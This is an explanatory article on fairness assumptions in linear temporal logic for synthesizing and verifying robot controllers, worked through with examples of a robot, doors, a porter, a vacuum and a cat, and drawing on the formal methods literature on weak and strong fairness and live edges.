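# Fairness assumptions in temporal logic specifications for autonomous agents

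## What do temporal logic specifications say about a robot and its surroundings?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how things change over time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, and roboticists later used it to specify missions, such as visiting the kitchen, repeatedly checking both ends of the corridor, and staying off the wet floor. Because an LTL formula has an exact meaning, software can build a controller that satisfies it or check whether an existing controller does. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) presents a framework for building robot controllers from a model of the robot, a task written in a fragment of LTL, and a class of admissible environments.

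Fairness assumptions help define that class of environments. A robot works among doors, people and other machines that it does not control. If a door may stay shut forever, no controller can guarantee to get the robot through. Designers therefore make an assumption about the door, typically that it will always open again, however long it stays shut. An assumption that rules out this kind of permanent obstruction is a fairness assumption.

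### A robot, a door and a trace

As an example, a robot starts in a hall H, and its only route to a room B is through a doorway A. The robot can always move between H and A, but it can move between A and B, in either direction, only when a door is open. The robot doesn't control the door. Whatever does (a person, a draught, another robot) counts as the environment.

At each time step, the environment first sets the door open or shut. The robot sees the result, and then stays where it is or moves one place. Because the robot moves after the door is set, a robot waiting in A can use a door that opens for a single step, but a robot in H can't, because it can get only as far as A before the environment sets the door again.

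A trace is an infinite sequence of steps, each recording which basic statements, or propositions, are true. Here there are four propositions: open, inH, inA and inB, where the last three give the robot's place after its move. One trace begins

{inA}, {inA}, {open, inB}, {inB}, …

The robot went to the doorway, waited one step behind a shut door, crossed when the door opened, and stayed in the room while the door shut behind it.

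Real runs end, and the standard way to make them infinite, used in *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), is to repeat the final state forever. Steps need not have a fixed length. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists several ways to divide a robot's movement into steps: one for each change in the propositions, one for each map cell the robot enters, or one for each tick of a clock. In every case, LTL describes only the order of the steps, so a door that opens once a century, forever, counts as opening infinitely often.

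Propositions can describe the robot, its surroundings or both. Tumova and colleagues give "There is a cup on the table" as a statement whose truth does not depend on where the robot is, and the robot's safe distance from a human as one that depends on both the robot and the human. In the door example, the environment alone determines whether open is true, and the robot alone determines its own location, within the limits of the building.

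### The operators

LTL adds four main operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→).

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next step |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step ("eventually") |
| G p | p holds now and at every later step ("always") |
| p U q | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that ("until") |

A formula is true of a trace if it holds at the first step. The rule about the door then becomes

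G((inA ∧ X inB) → X open)

together with its mirror image for the way back. The X in front of "open" comes from the turn order: a crossing appears in the trace at the step where the robot is first on the far side, and the door setting at that same step is the one that counts.

It is easy to write a formula that looks right but allows unintended behavior. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies this formula even though it reached the office first. Adding (¬office) U kitchen fixes this by keeping the robot out of the office until it has been to the kitchen.

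### "Always eventually" and "eventually always"

Most of the work in this subject falls to two combinations of F and G, and they are easy to mix up.

GF p, "always eventually p", is true if at every step p holds then or at a later step, which means that p holds at infinitely many steps. FG p, "eventually always p", is true if p holds forever from some step on. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, named these properties recurrence and persistence.

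Two doors show the difference:

- The swinging door: open, shut, open, shut, and so on forever.
- The settling door: shut, shut, open, open, and open ever after.

GF open is true of both doors, since each is open at infinitely many steps. FG open is true only of the settling door, because the swinging door keeps shutting and so there is no step after which it is always open. In general, FG p implies GF p, but the swinging door is a counterexample to the converse.

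The two forms are also tied together by negation. Suppose GF open is false. Then the door is open at only finitely many steps, so there is a last one (or there was never one at all), and after it the door stays shut forever. That is FG ¬open. The algebra is just as short. "Not always" is "eventually not", and "not eventually" is "always not", so

¬GF p = F¬F p = FG ¬p.

By the same reasoning, ¬FG p = GF ¬p. If a door does not open infinitely often, it eventually stays shut forever, which fairness assumptions are meant to rule out.

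"Eventually always" (FG) expresses persistence. People sometimes loosely call it a fairness condition, which can do harm. A designer who assumes FG open assumes that the door will one day open and never shut again. That is false of nearly every door, and a robot needs far less in order to cross. Zhu, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019), in *LTLf Synthesis with Fairness and Stability Assumptions*, use GF as their basic form of fairness and call FG "stability". The confusion may come partly from the way textbooks phrase fairness. Manna and Pnueli describe one common kind as a ban on a transition being, from some point on, "continually enabled but never taken". The banned behavior is a persistence property, so the ban, which is its negation, is a recurrence property.

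### Two missions

The robot in the example has one of two missions.

- Delivery: F inB. The robot must reach the room at least once.
- Patrol: GF inH ∧ GF inB. The robot must keep returning to both the hall and the room.

Delivery and patrol are both common requirements in robotics. Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature and organized them into 22 patterns. Delivery is their "Visit" pattern with a single location, and patrol is their "Patrolling" pattern with two. In one of their examples, a robot goes to locations 1, 2 and 3 and then alternates between 1 and 3 forever. It has visited all three locations but has not patrolled them, because the GF form requires it to keep returning to location 2 as well. The patterns seem to cover most of what people write in practice. The team also gathered 1,251 existing mission specifications and could obtain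 1,154 of them from the catalog.

### What a finite record can show

The door rule is a different kind of requirement from the delivery mission. If the robot passes through a shut door, it breaks the rule at a particular step, and nothing that happens later can undo that. But if the robot has not yet reached B, the mission has not definitely failed, because the robot may still get there.

Alpern and Schneider turned this difference into definitions. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning with no continuation that satisfies the property. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. A finite trace can therefore be enough to show that a safety property has failed, but never that a liveness property has. Many formulas combine the two. For example, p U q combines the safety property that p is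 never false before q becomes true with the liveness property that q eventually becomes true. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

A specification needs both a safety part and a liveness part. Manna and Pnueli warn that a program can obey a specification that lists only prohibitions by doing nothing. A robot that stays in H forever never goes through a shut door, and only the liveness part of its specification, F inB, rules out this behavior.

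Fairness assumptions of the form GF p are also liveness properties, so no finite period of observation can confirm or refute them. If an engineer watches the door for a month and never sees it open, GF open may still be true, because the door could start opening later. If the door opens every few minutes, GF open may still be false, because the door might jam next year and stay shut. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) make the point about liveness violations in general, noting that an event that has not happened yet might still happen if one waits longer. Adding a deadline produces a safety property, which observation can refute. For example, ten consecutive shut steps refute "The door is never shut for ten steps in a row."

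### Strategies and realizability

A mission formula divides traces into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. Even if some traces satisfy the formula, the robot may be unable to bring one about, because it chooses only part of the trace.

The usual way to handle this is to divide the propositions between two players. The environment controls some of them (here, open) and the agent controls the rest (inH, inA and inB). They take turns forever, and the agent wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula. A strategy for the agent is a rule that fixes its next move from the history so far. Zhu and colleagues write it as a function

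g : (2^𝒳)⁺ → 2^𝒴

where 𝒳 is the set of environment variables and 𝒴 the set of agent variables. The input is the finite list of everything the environment has done, up to and including the current step, and the output is the agent's move. The agent's own past moves do not appear in the input because the strategy already determines them. Zhu and colleagues let the environment move first, as in the door example, and note that a small modification gives the version where the agent moves first. In that version the robot would have to commit itself before knowing whether the door was open.

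A specification is realizable if the agent has one strategy that wins against every possible behavior of the environment. This is a stronger demand than it may seem. Consider the odd requirement that the robot be in A exactly when the door will be open at the next step:

G(inA ↔ X open).

For every sequence of door settings, some sequence of moves between H and A satisfies the formula. But no strategy can guarantee one, because a strategy can use only the past and the present. The robot would have to choose its place first, and the environment could then set the door to make that choice fail.

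In the building with the door, F inA is realizable because the way from H to A is always free. F inB is not realizable because the environment can shut the door at every step, and then no controller can get the robot past A.

### Assumption implies guarantee

The standard remedy is to promise less. The agent no longer has to succeed against every environment, only against those that behave in a stated way. The specification takes the form

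assumption → guarantee

and for the two missions, with the simplest fairness assumption, it becomes

GF open → F inB (delivery)

GF open → (GF inH ∧ GF inB) (patrol).

The rules of movement always hold, even when the environment breaks an assumption, because they describe facts about the building, such as that the robot cannot walk through a shut door.

Larger specifications have more conditions on each side of the arrow. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) synthesize high-level controllers for drones and other robots. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, they divide both the assumption and the guarantee into conditions on the start, safety conditions, and liveness conditions. An assumption about the start might be that the door is shut at the first step. A safety assumption might be that the door, once open, stays open for at least two steps. GF open is a liveness assumption.

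The arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of logic. An assumption and a guarantee can each hold or fail, which gives four cases. Bloem and colleagues point out that the formula is false in only one of them, when the environment satisfies the assumption but the agent violates the guarantee. The agent therefore satisfies the formula whenever the assumption is false, even if it doesn't complete its mission, and this causes much trouble when assumptions are badly chosen.

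### Building a controller and checking one

A finished specification can be used for synthesis or verification. Synthesis searches for a strategy that realizes the specification. As Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman describe it, the result is either a controller for the robot to run or a proof that the specification is unrealizable. Verification determines whether every trace that can result from an existing controller satisfies the formula. The controller fixes the robot's behavior, so only the environment's behavior can still vary. The same formula can serve both purposes, and the tool that Menghi and colleagues built passes its specifications to both a planner and a model checker, a program that does verification.

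The two tasks can give answers that look contradictory. Take the delivery specification GF open → F inB. A robot that goes to A, waits there and crosses as soon as the door is open will satisfy it, so the specification is realizable. Now suppose that an engineer has written an impatient controller. It goes to A, crosses if the door is open at the next step, and otherwise walks back to H and tries again. Verification turns up this trace:

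{open, inA}, {inH}, {open, inA}, {inH}, …

The door opens each time the robot leaves H and is shut each time the robot stands in A ready to cross. The door is open infinitely often, so the environment satisfies the assumption, but the robot never reaches B. The impatient controller therefore fails the specification, although a controller that waited in A until the door opened would meet it.

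## Why must the environment relent again and again for a mission to be achievable?

A robot that waits in the doorway gets through only because the assumption GF open guarantees that the door will eventually be open. Without that assumption, neither delivery nor patrol is realizable from H.

### The blocking counterstrategy

The environment wins by shutting the door at every step. The robot then spends the whole trace in H and A, so both F inB and GF inB are false. This holds for every robot strategy, however much the robot senses or remembers. A robot that started in B would complete the delivery at once but still fail the patrol, because the shut door would keep it from the hall.

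A counterstrategy is an environment strategy that defeats every agent strategy. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, represent one as a finite state machine that sets the next values of the robot's sensors. The machine satisfies the specification's safety assumptions while preventing the robot from doing what the specification requires. For the door, a machine with a single state is enough, since it always outputs "shut".

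Raman and Kress-Gazit also distinguish two reasons why synthesis can fail. A specification is unsatisfiable if the robot cannot succeed in any environment, for example because it has to patrol rooms that no route connects. It is unrealizable if at least one environment can stop the robot, as in their example of an environment that cuts the workspace in two by closing a door. Delivery and patrol are unrealizable but satisfiable, since the robot could do both if the door were open when needed.

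The robot always has a legal move, since it can pace between H and A forever. Raman and Kress-Gazit call this livelock, as opposed to deadlock, and give a similar case. A robot at the left end of a hallway has to reach a goal at the right end, but it must not enter one region on the way while it senses a person. If it always senses a person, it can wander among the rooms on the left forever without breaking a rule or reaching the goal.

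In the kinds of game that Zhu and colleagues study, exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy from any state. If the agent doesn't have one, the environment does, and an engineer can examine the environment's strategy and ask whether the real surroundings would ever behave that way.

The same kind of blocking occurs wherever something outside the agent's control can repeatedly prevent progress. In the robot controllers of Conner and colleagues, the environment decides whether each action succeeds. Motion planning may fail because of a closed door, and flying a trajectory may fail because of a low battery. If an action can fail at all, the environment can make it fail every time, which can make the specification unrealizable. *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* (Banerjee, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from software,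 such as a scheduler that never picks a particular thread. It also describes a game with two positions, p and q, in which the agent needs the play to visit q infinitely often. At p, the environment chooses whether to stay or go to q, so it can win by always staying.

### An unrealizable mission can still succeed in a real building

A mission can be unrealizable even if the behavior that defeats the robot is very rare. A specification with no assumptions contains no information about how a door behaves, so a mission that requires going through the door is unrealizable whether people use it every few minutes or someone has bricked it up.

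Bloem and colleagues point out that standard synthesis considers only the worst case. If the agent cannot succeed against every environment, synthesis returns "unrealizable" rather than a controller that succeeds whenever it can. If a door might stay shut forever, for example, the designer gets no controller for going through it, even though going to the door and waiting would work at nearly every real door.

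*Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis* (Schmuck and Majumdar, 2015) discusses a robot that must reach a particular room in a six-story office building. The environment can defeat it by keeping "a couple of doors closed forever". Schmuck and Majumdar consider this possible but very unlikely, because employees always eventually enter or leave their offices. The assumptions they propose are all recurrence conditions: blocked staircases always eventually clear, closed doors always eventually re-open, and moving obstacles always eventually leave a way out of the room.

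In classical synthesis, the robot cannot rely on what it learns from the door's past behavior. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (2021) notes that the environment may change its behavior arbitrarily, within its limits, at any time. A door that has opened every morning for ten years may shut tonight and never open again. The designer therefore has to add some restriction on the environment. The paper limits how much memory the environment can use, whereas a fairness assumption limits what the environment can withhold in the long run.

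Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) write in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* that missing assumptions are a common cause of unrealizability. They encountered several specifications with this problem while formalizing hardware designs. The remedy for the door is to add an assumption, and there are several candidates.

### Four assumptions about the door

A good assumption must make the mission realizable and be true of the real door. A stronger assumption makes the robot's task easier but is true of fewer doors. The table lists the candidates from weakest to strongest. Xⁿ stands for n copies of X in a row, so Xⁿ open means the door is open n steps from now.

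| Assumption | Delivery from H | Patrol from H | What the door has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| F open | unrealizable | unrealizable | open at least once |
| GF open | realizable | realizable | open infinitely often, with gaps of any length |
| G(open ∨ X open ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ⁻¹ open) | realizable | realizable | open at least once in every k steps |
| G open | realizable | realizable | never shut |

Each assumption implies the ones above it. A robot strategy that works under GF open therefore also works under the two stronger assumptions, and a single proof covers all three.

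The assumption F open, that the door opens at least once, does not guarantee delivery, even though delivery takes only one crossing. The environment can open the door at the first step, when the robot can get only from H to A, and then keep it shut forever. This trace satisfies F open but not F inB.

F open is too weak an assumption because a single opening satisfies it permanently. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) makes the general point that a monitor checking whether a good state is eventually reached can stop once it is, because nothing later can change the result. Likewise, the environment can stop cooperating after one opening, and it chooses when that opening comes.

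A simple repair for delivery is to assume XF open, which means that the door opens at some step after the first, and by then the robot can be waiting in A. But the number of X's needed depends on the floor plan. If the robot needed five moves to reach the doorway, the formula would need five X's. No finite number of openings is enough for patrol, because after the last one the robot is stuck on one side of the door and can never visit the other again.

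Under **G open**, the door never shuts, so the robot walks from H to A to B and arrives at the second step. But the whole difficulty came from shut doors, which this assumption rules out. If the door is shut for even one step, the assumption fails, and from then on the specification requires only that the robot follow the rules of movement, so a controller built on this assumption need not respond sensibly to a shut door.

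Chatterjee and colleagues describe the same problem in a circuit that must eventually grant every request. The circuit must withhold the grant one step after any "cancel" signal, so an environment that cancels at every step blocks all grants. Assuming G ¬cancel makes the specification realizable, but they call this assumption undesirable because the resulting system would ignore the cancel signal. They prefer GF ¬cancel but aren't fully satisfied with it, because it requires pauses in the canceling even when nobody has made a request. Similarly, GF open requires more than the delivery mission needs, because the door must keep opening even after the robot has arrived, though this extra requirement is harmless for most doors.

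**The door is open at least once in every k steps.** This assumption allows the door to shut but limits how long the robot's tasks can take. The robot is in A after the first step, and the door is open at least once in the next k, so the delivery is complete by step k + 1. On patrol, the robot waits at most k steps for each crossing and spends two more steps going from A to H and back, so it returns to B at least once every 2k + 2 steps.

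The difficulty is knowing k. The designer can look it up for a door on a timer but can only guess it for an office door. A small k will be wrong the first time the office closes for a long weekend, and a k large enough to be safe may set the deadline too late to be useful. An observer can at least tell when the door has stayed shut past the bound.

There may also be no k for which the bounded assumption holds. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (Jacobs, Sakr and Zimmermann, 2019) shows how to take a sequence in which an event happens at least once in every k steps and make each wait between occurrences longer than the last. The event still happens infinitely often, but no bound holds. For example, the door could be shut for one step and then open, shut for two steps and then open, shut for three steps and then open, and so on. This door satisfies GF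 open but violates the bounded assumption for every k.

Unlike F open, the assumption GF open can't be satisfied once and for all by any finite stretch of behavior. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) uses this fact in a proof about monitoring.

The assumption is hard to check by watching the door, but it gives the robot what it needs. Even if the environment opens the door a thousand times while the robot is somewhere else, it must still open the door again.

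### Go to the door, wait, cross

Under GF open, the robot can complete the delivery with three rules:

- In H, move to A.
- In A, cross if the door is open, and otherwise stay.
- In B, stay.

These rules work on every trace where GF open is true. Suppose the robot follows them on such a trace. At the first step it moves from H to A, whatever the door does. Because the door opens infinitely often, it is open at some later step. Let t be the earliest such step. Between the first step and t the door is shut, so the robot stays in A. At t the environment opens the door, and because the robot moves after the door is set, it sees the open door and crosses. So inB is true at step t, and F inB is true of the trace.

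The proof uses the facts that the robot can reach A without help from the environment, can stay there indefinitely, and sees the door's setting before it moves. If the robot could not wait in A, the environment could open the door only when the robot was elsewhere, and GF open would not be enough.

Patrol requires the robot to remember whether it last visited B or H, because when it stands in A with the door open, it should sometimes go on to B and sometimes turn back to H. After visiting H, it goes to A, waits for the door to open and crosses to B. After visiting B, it waits there for the door to open, crosses to A and goes on to H.

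Each of these journeys takes finitely many steps, because the robot walks for at most two steps and its wait ends, since there is always another opening to come. The robot therefore completes infinitely many journeys and visits both H and B infinitely often, which satisfies GF inH ∧ GF inB, as the mission requires.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) describes a very similar strategy, in which a robot in a maze waits for a moving obstacle to get out of its way and then moves. They repeat this cycle infinitely many times.

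The robot also can't avoid its task by making the assumption false, because the environment alone controls whether the door is open and can always open it infinitely often. Zhu and colleagues note that no agent strategy can win merely by falsifying an assumption that the environment can always satisfy.

GF open is the weakest assumption about the door that makes patrol realizable. Suppose another assumption about the door alone also makes patrol realizable. Then the robot has a strategy that completes the patrol for every sequence of door settings satisfying it. A patrolling robot crosses the doorway infinitely often, and every crossing needs an open door. The door must therefore be open infinitely often in each of those sequences, so the assumption implies GF open.

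For delivery, the same reasoning shows that XF open is the weakest assumption that works. Designers still have good reason to write GF open, because it doesn't have to change when the hall gets longer or the robot starts somewhere else. Chatterjee and colleagues show that some other specifications have no single weakest assumption.

### No deadline

GF open guarantees that the robot will eventually arrive, but puts no limit on how long that takes. The environment can keep the door shut for a million steps and open it regularly afterward. The assumption still holds and the delivery succeeds, but only after step one million. The same argument works for any number of steps, so no strategy can guarantee delivery by a fixed time.

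In *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018) prove that if a task can be finished in finitely many steps and is realizable without any assumption about the environment, the agent has a strategy that always finishes within some fixed number of steps. With an assumption, such a strategy may not exist. In their example, the environment will eventually give a signal, and the agent must stay silent until the signal comes and then answer at once. Waiting for the signal is a winning strategy, but for any limit of B steps, the environment can hold the signal back until step B + 1.

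The robot can satisfy GF inH ∧ GF inB even if the waits between its crossings grow without limit. If the door opens only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each crossing comes about ten times later than the one before. A robot whose battery lasts an hour may run out of power during one of the waits, even though both the assumption and the proof are correct. A designer who needs the robot to arrive in time needs a stronger assumption, such as the bounded condition.

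The lack of a deadline also means the robot must never give up. Suppose a controller leaves the doorway for good after the door has been shut for a thousand steps. The environment can wait for it to leave and then open the door again and again. GF open is then true, but the robot is not there to cross, so the controller fails the specification.

### The vacuum cleaner and the cat

Camacho and colleagues illustrate the need for such assumptions with a robot vacuum. It has to clean a living room and a bedroom, but it must not vacuum a room while the cat is there, because the robot scares her. The environment controls where the cat is and which rooms are clean. The robot controls only which room it vacuums, and it can vacuum at most one at a time.

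The example begins with rules about how the household works. A clean room stays clean, vacuuming a room correctly makes it clean, a dirty room becomes clean only if the robot vacuums it, and the cat is always in exactly one of the two rooms. These rules are necessary but not sufficient, because the cat may stay in a dirty room forever and block the robot, as the shut door did. The rules limit where the cat can be at each step, but none of them requires it to leave.

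So they add the assumption that the cat eventually leaves each room:

F ¬catIn(bedroom) ∧ F ¬catIn(living room).

The robot can now vacuum the room without the cat, wait until she leaves the other room, and vacuum that one too.

This assumption uses F rather than GF, although F open was too weak for the robot in the hall. The vacuum can act as soon as a room is free, whereas a robot in H is still one move from the doorway when the door opens. The cat is also always in one of the two rooms, so exactly one room is free at the first step, and the vacuum can clean it immediately. The cat is then in the other room and has yet to leave it.

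A small change to the house would make F too weak here as well. Suppose the cat can also go into the garden and starts there. Both rooms are free at the first step, which already satisfies both halves of the assumption. But the robot can vacuum only one room in that step, and the cat can then settle in the other and never leave. With GF in place of F, she would have to leave that room again, so the robot could wait for her to go.

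## Which kind of fairness does a given disturbance call for?

GF open works for a door that opens and shuts regardless of what the robot does, as long as the robot can cross in one step and has only that door to wait for. If either condition fails, GF open may still hold without helping the robot, because the environment controls when the door opens. Other disturbances depend on the robot's actions. For example, a jammed gripper won't close on a cup unless the robot tries to pick the cup up. These cases need other assumptions, several of which come from the study of concurrent programs.

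### A crossing that takes two steps

Suppose the threshold is deep enough that the robot needs two steps to cross it. The robot enters at a step when the door is open and reaches B only if the door is still open at the next step. Otherwise it has to back out into A.

The swinging door (open, shut, open, shut, …) now blocks the mission forever, because it always shuts before the robot can finish crossing. GF open is true, but the robot never reaches B.

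A small change repairs the assumption:

GF(open ∧ X open).

The robot doesn't have to predict anything, even though the formula refers to the next step. It starts to cross whenever the door is open and backs out whenever the door shuts. Eventually the door is open for two steps in a row. At the first of these steps the robot is either starting to cross or already halfway, so it is in B by the second.

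A crossing of n steps needs the door to be open for n steps in a row. If the designer doesn't know n, it is enough to assume that, for every n, the door is open for n steps in a row infinitely often. FG open also covers every n, but it is a stronger assumption because it requires the door to eventually stay open for good. A door that opens for one step, then two, then three, and so on, shutting for a step in between, satisfies the weaker assumption but not FG open.

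Schmuck, Thejaswini and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions*, give an example with the same flaw. A player can keep making requests, and the environment must grant infinitely many of them. If the player needs two grants in a row, the environment can defeat it by never giving two together. Banerjee and colleagues contrast this with an environment that picks between two outcomes at random, where every finite sequence of outcomes, including two openings in a row, would occur infinitely often with probability one. Fairness requires each outcome to keep occurring but lets the environment choose the order.

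The same problem arises when two conditions have to hold together. *Finitary Fairness* (Alur and Henzinger, 1998) uses a program with two processes, one that flips a variable x between true and false and one that keeps adding 1 to a number y. If both processes run infinitely often, then x is true infinitely often and y is even infinitely often. If the processes strictly alternate, both also happen at the same moment infinitely often. But a less regular schedule that is still fair to both processes can make x true only while y is odd. So a robot that needs a door to be open and the floor behind it to be clear at the same time needs the assumption GF(open ∧ clear), because GF open ∧ GF clear doesn't guarantee that the two ever hold together.

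### Two doors

Now suppose that crossing takes one step again, but the hall has two doorways, A1 and A2, each with its own door into B. The robot needs at least one step to get from one doorway to the other. Since either door will do, a designer might assume

GF(open1 ∨ open2).

The environment can satisfy this and still keep the robot out by opening one door at every step, but never the one where the robot is standing. When the robot is in A1, the environment opens door 2 and shuts door 1. Otherwise, it opens door 1 and shuts door 2.

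GF open1 ∨ GF open2 is equivalent to GF(open1 ∨ open2), even though it seems to require that one particular door keeps opening. If some door is open at infinitely many steps, at least one of the two doors must be open at infinitely many of them. The converse is immediate.

Either half of the disjunction would be enough by itself. Under GF open1 the robot waits in A1, and under GF open2 it waits in A2. But the disjunction doesn't specify which door will keep opening, and the environment can choose after seeing where the robot goes. If the robot settles in A1, the environment opens only door 2 from then on, which satisfies the disjunction by making GF open2 true but leaves the robot waiting forever.

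The designer can repair the assumption by specifying that one particular door is open infinitely often, as in GF open1, or that both are, as in GF open1 ∧ GF open2. A persistence assumption works even as a disjunction, such as FG open1 ∨ FG open2. A robot that tries the doors in turn will then eventually reach one that is permanently open, and the environment can no longer shut it when the robot arrives.

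### Impartiality, justice and fairness

The assumptions so far are only about the doors. An assumption that describes a disturbance responding to the robot needs a condition, and the standard conditions come from work on computer programs. In *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness*, Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi (1981) wanted to prove that programs made of several processes terminate. Such a program may run forever only because one process never gets a turn, so they looked for a reasonable way to exclude those runs.

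They call a transition enabled in a state if it can occur there, and they define three kinds of infinite run. The formulas express these definitions in LTL.

| Their name | Condition on each transition | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | it occurs infinitely often | GF taken |
| Just | if it is enabled at every step from some point on, it occurs infinitely often | FG enabled → GF taken |
| Fair | if it is enabled infinitely often, it occurs infinitely often | GF enabled → GF taken |

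Every impartial run is fair, and every fair run is just. Impartiality is therefore the strongest assumption of the three and justice the weakest.

Impartiality is too strong an assumption. Lehmann and colleagues consider a program in which one process executes a single instruction and stops while the other counts upward forever. The finished process can't run again, so no infinite run of the program is impartial. The program therefore "terminates on every impartial run", although it never terminates.

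Justice, on the other hand, can be too weak. In their example, two processes share a lock, and each must hold it to enter a critical section of its code. Process 2 repeatedly takes and releases the lock while process 1 waits. Process 1 can't take the lock while process 2 has it, so its transition for taking the lock is never continuously enabled, and it may wait forever in a just run. But the transition is enabled each time the lock is free, which happens infinitely often, so in a fair run process 1 eventually enters its critical section.

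Justice is now usually called weak fairness, and what Lehmann and colleagues called fairness is now called strong fairness or compassion. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) traces both ideas to two still earlier notions, "response to insistence" and "response to persistence". The second corresponds to strong fairness, so "persistence" here means repetition and is unrelated to FG p.

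### A door with a porter

Suppose a porter controls the single door and opens it only for a robot waiting in the doorway. GF open is the wrong assumption here, because the door stays shut forever if the robot never goes there. Weak fairness describes the porter better:

FG inA → GF open.

This assumption is enough for delivery. The robot goes to A and waits. If the door never opened again, the robot would stay in A forever, and the assumption would then require the door to open infinitely often, which is a contradiction. So the door eventually opens and the robot crosses. The assumption is weaker than GF open, because GF open makes the implication true whatever the robot does.

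Weak fairness doesn't suit a robot that has to leave the doorway from time to time, perhaps to recharge in the hall. FG inA is then false, and the assumption requires nothing of the porter. Strong fairness covers this robot:

GF inA → GF(inA ∧ X open).

The right-hand side has to include the robot's position because, with plain GF open there, the porter could wait for the robot to leave before opening the door. The formula as written requires that if the robot keeps coming back, the door will open infinitely often just after a step at which the robot is in the doorway. The impatient controller, which walks back to H whenever the door doesn't open immediately, fails under GF open but succeeds under this assumption.

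Strong fairness can also require more than a reasonable environment provides. Van Glabbeek and Höfner illustrate this with a clerk who serves customers at three windows. Weak fairness would let her serve window 1 forever, because she can't serve anyone else while she is busy, so service at the other windows is never continuously enabled. Strong fairness rules this out, but it also requires her to serve window 3, where a customer turns up briefly each day. He always arrives just after she starts at window 1 and leaves just before she finishes at window 2, so she never serves him if she goes around the windows in order. Van Glabbeek and Höfner think a manager could reasonably accept this and blame the customer.

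They propose an intermediate form, which they call strong weak fairness:

(FG requested ∧ GF enabled) → GF taken.

The request must persist permanently, but the opportunity to meet it may come and go. This covers a customer who stays at window 2, but not the one who keeps leaving.

The form also suits a jammed gripper. The robot's goal of holding the cup is the standing request, each attempt is an opportunity, and a successful grasp is the response. Weak fairness on the attempts would not be enough, because the gripper has to open and back off between them, so no attempt goes on continuously.

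Conner and colleagues deal with failed actions by recording that an action is still pending and assuming

GF(pending → X completed).

This assumption is a form of weak fairness, although it looks like an unconditional recurrence. "Pending → X completed" means "not pending, or completed at the next step", and GF distributes over "or", so the assumption is equivalent to FG pending → GF completed. As Conner and colleagues point out, the controller itself sets and clears "pending", so whether the assumption holds depends partly on when the robot does so.

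### Live edges and live groups

Synthesis algorithms usually work on a game graph. Its vertices are situations in which one player has to move, and its edges are the possible moves. Schmuck and colleagues express fairness assumptions by marking some of the environment's edges.

A **live edge** is an edge e that the environment must take infinitely often if the play visits the edge's starting vertex u infinitely often:

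GF u → GF e.

This is also called strong transition fairness. The strong assumption about the porter is an example, where u is the situation "the robot is in A and the environment is about to set the door" and e is the move that opens the door. Schmuck and colleagues suggest live edges for actions that a well-built machine eventually completes, such as landing an aircraft or grasping an object. *Fair Quantitative Games* (2025) extends the idea to games on weighted graphs, in which moves use up or restore energy.

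Marking edges as live can assume too much when the mission requires memory. To plan the two-step crossing, the algorithm has to record whether the robot is already halfway across. This splits the single situation "robot in A" into two, "not started" and "halfway", and the single edge "open the door" into two edges. If the designer marks both edges as live, the environment can't keep shutting the door on a robot that is halfway, so the crossing is guaranteed. The original assumption doesn't guarantee the crossing, because it still allows the swinging door, which always opens when the robot has not started and always shuts when it is halfway.

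The correct translation is a **live group**, a set H of edges. If the play visits the starting vertices of H infinitely often, the environment must take at least one edge in H infinitely often:

GF src(H) → GF H,

where src(H) is the set of starting vertices. The swinging door satisfies this by opening only when the robot has not started, so the mission is unrealizable, as it should be. Live groups also appear when a designer combines models of several components that have live edges of their own, although they can make synthesis much harder.

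A live group is the wrong choice when the robot needs one particular edge in it. Suppose the robot is standing in A1 and needs to go through door 1, but the environment can open either door 1 or door 2. If these two edges form a live group, the environment can open door 2 every time. If each is a live edge, the environment must open both doors infinitely often while the robot stands there, and the robot gets through. Schmuck and colleagues describe the live group as disjunctive transition fairness and the separate live edges as conjunctive transition fairness.

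### Progress that depends on holding a course

Some actions succeed only if the robot continues them without interruption. A robot driving across a room will arrive if it holds its course, but it may never arrive if it keeps changing direction.

Schmuck and colleagues give the example of a robot with two target regions and a motion controller for each. An operator can change the desired target at any moment. A real robot would reach its target if the same controller ran without interruption, but in the abstract game the environment can keep it "still on the way" forever. A live edge from "controller 1 running" to "at target 1" would exclude that behavior, but this assumption is too strong because it would also guarantee arrival for a robot that switched controllers at every step. Such a robot might just jitter in the middle of the room.

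A **persistent live group** avoids this. It consists of a region S, a set C of the robot's choices, and a target T inside S, with the formula

G(G(S ∧ the robot keeps choosing from C) → F T).

If the robot stays in S and keeps choosing from C, it eventually reaches T. Van Glabbeek and Höfner show that G(G p → F q) is equivalent to FG p → GF q, so this is weak fairness again, except that the condition includes the robot's own continued choices from C.

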